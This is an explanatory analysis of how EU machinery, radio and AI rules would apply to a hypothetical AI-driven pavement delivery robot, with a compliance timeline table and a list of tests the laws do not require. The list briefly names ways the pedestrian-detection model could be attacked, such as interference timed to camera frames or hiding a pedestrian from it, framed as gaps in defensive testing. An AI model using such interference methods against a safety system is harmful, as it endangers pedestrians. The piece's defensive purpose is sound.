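Suppose a company starts selling a delivery robot in the EU in March 2027. The robot travels on pavements at up to 18 km/h and uses an AI model to detect pedestrians. It would probably count as machinery, because EU approval rules for cars generally cover vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h. National traffic law would still determine where it may travel.

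The company would first have to find out whether it needs an independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation reserves its strictest procedures for certain products, including machine-learning systems that ensure safety and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A model that keeps learning while in use clearly fits this description, but it is less clear whether the description covers a model that is trained before sale and then stays fixed. The company should settle this early, since an independent assessor might require design changes.

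The table shows what the company would have to demonstrate, and from when.

| Subject | What the maker must show | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| People and obstacles | the robot detects people, animals and obstacles where a collision would be dangerous | 20 January 2027 |
| Interference | outside radiation does not interfere with operation, and protective devices stay effective or trigger a stop | 20 January 2027 |
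| Attacks and tampering | controls withstand foreseeable attacks, and the robot protects critical data and records interventions | 20 January 2027 |
| Records | the robot can keep safety-software records for five years and, if its behaviour is self-evolving, data on safety decisions for one | 20 January 2027 |
| Cybersecurity | the robot protects its data, limits ways in and can receive security updates | 11 December 2027 |
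| AI robustness | the model meets requirements that reflect Article 15 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

Because the robot contains radios, it must also meet the EMC requirement in the EU's Radio Equipment Directive. If the Commission takes all the time it is allowed, the robot could be on sale for about 17 months before the AI requirements apply.

Even after August 2028, the company could comply without answering several questions that matter to a pedestrian. None of the EU laws above specifically requires:

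- a minimum distance or transmitter power at which the robot must resist deliberate interference
- a test with signals timed to the camera's frames
- an attempt by outside experts who know the robot's alarms to hide a pedestrian from it
- a limit on how often the model may miss people during interference
- a check of the weights at set intervals while the robot is working
- a tamper-resistant chip or enclosure.

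The future requirements for AI in machinery could include some of these. A limit on missed pedestrians would be especially useful because it would apply whatever caused the misses and let the maker choose between a better shield, an alarm and a more robust model.

The company could also make its records more useful by having each robot store the number of missing image rows and the noise in the black pixels. If a robot stores only its decision that the path was clear, an investigator can't distinguish interference from an ordinary mistake by the model. At 8 bytes per frame and 30 frames a second, a robot working ten hours a day would produce only about 3 GB of this data a year.
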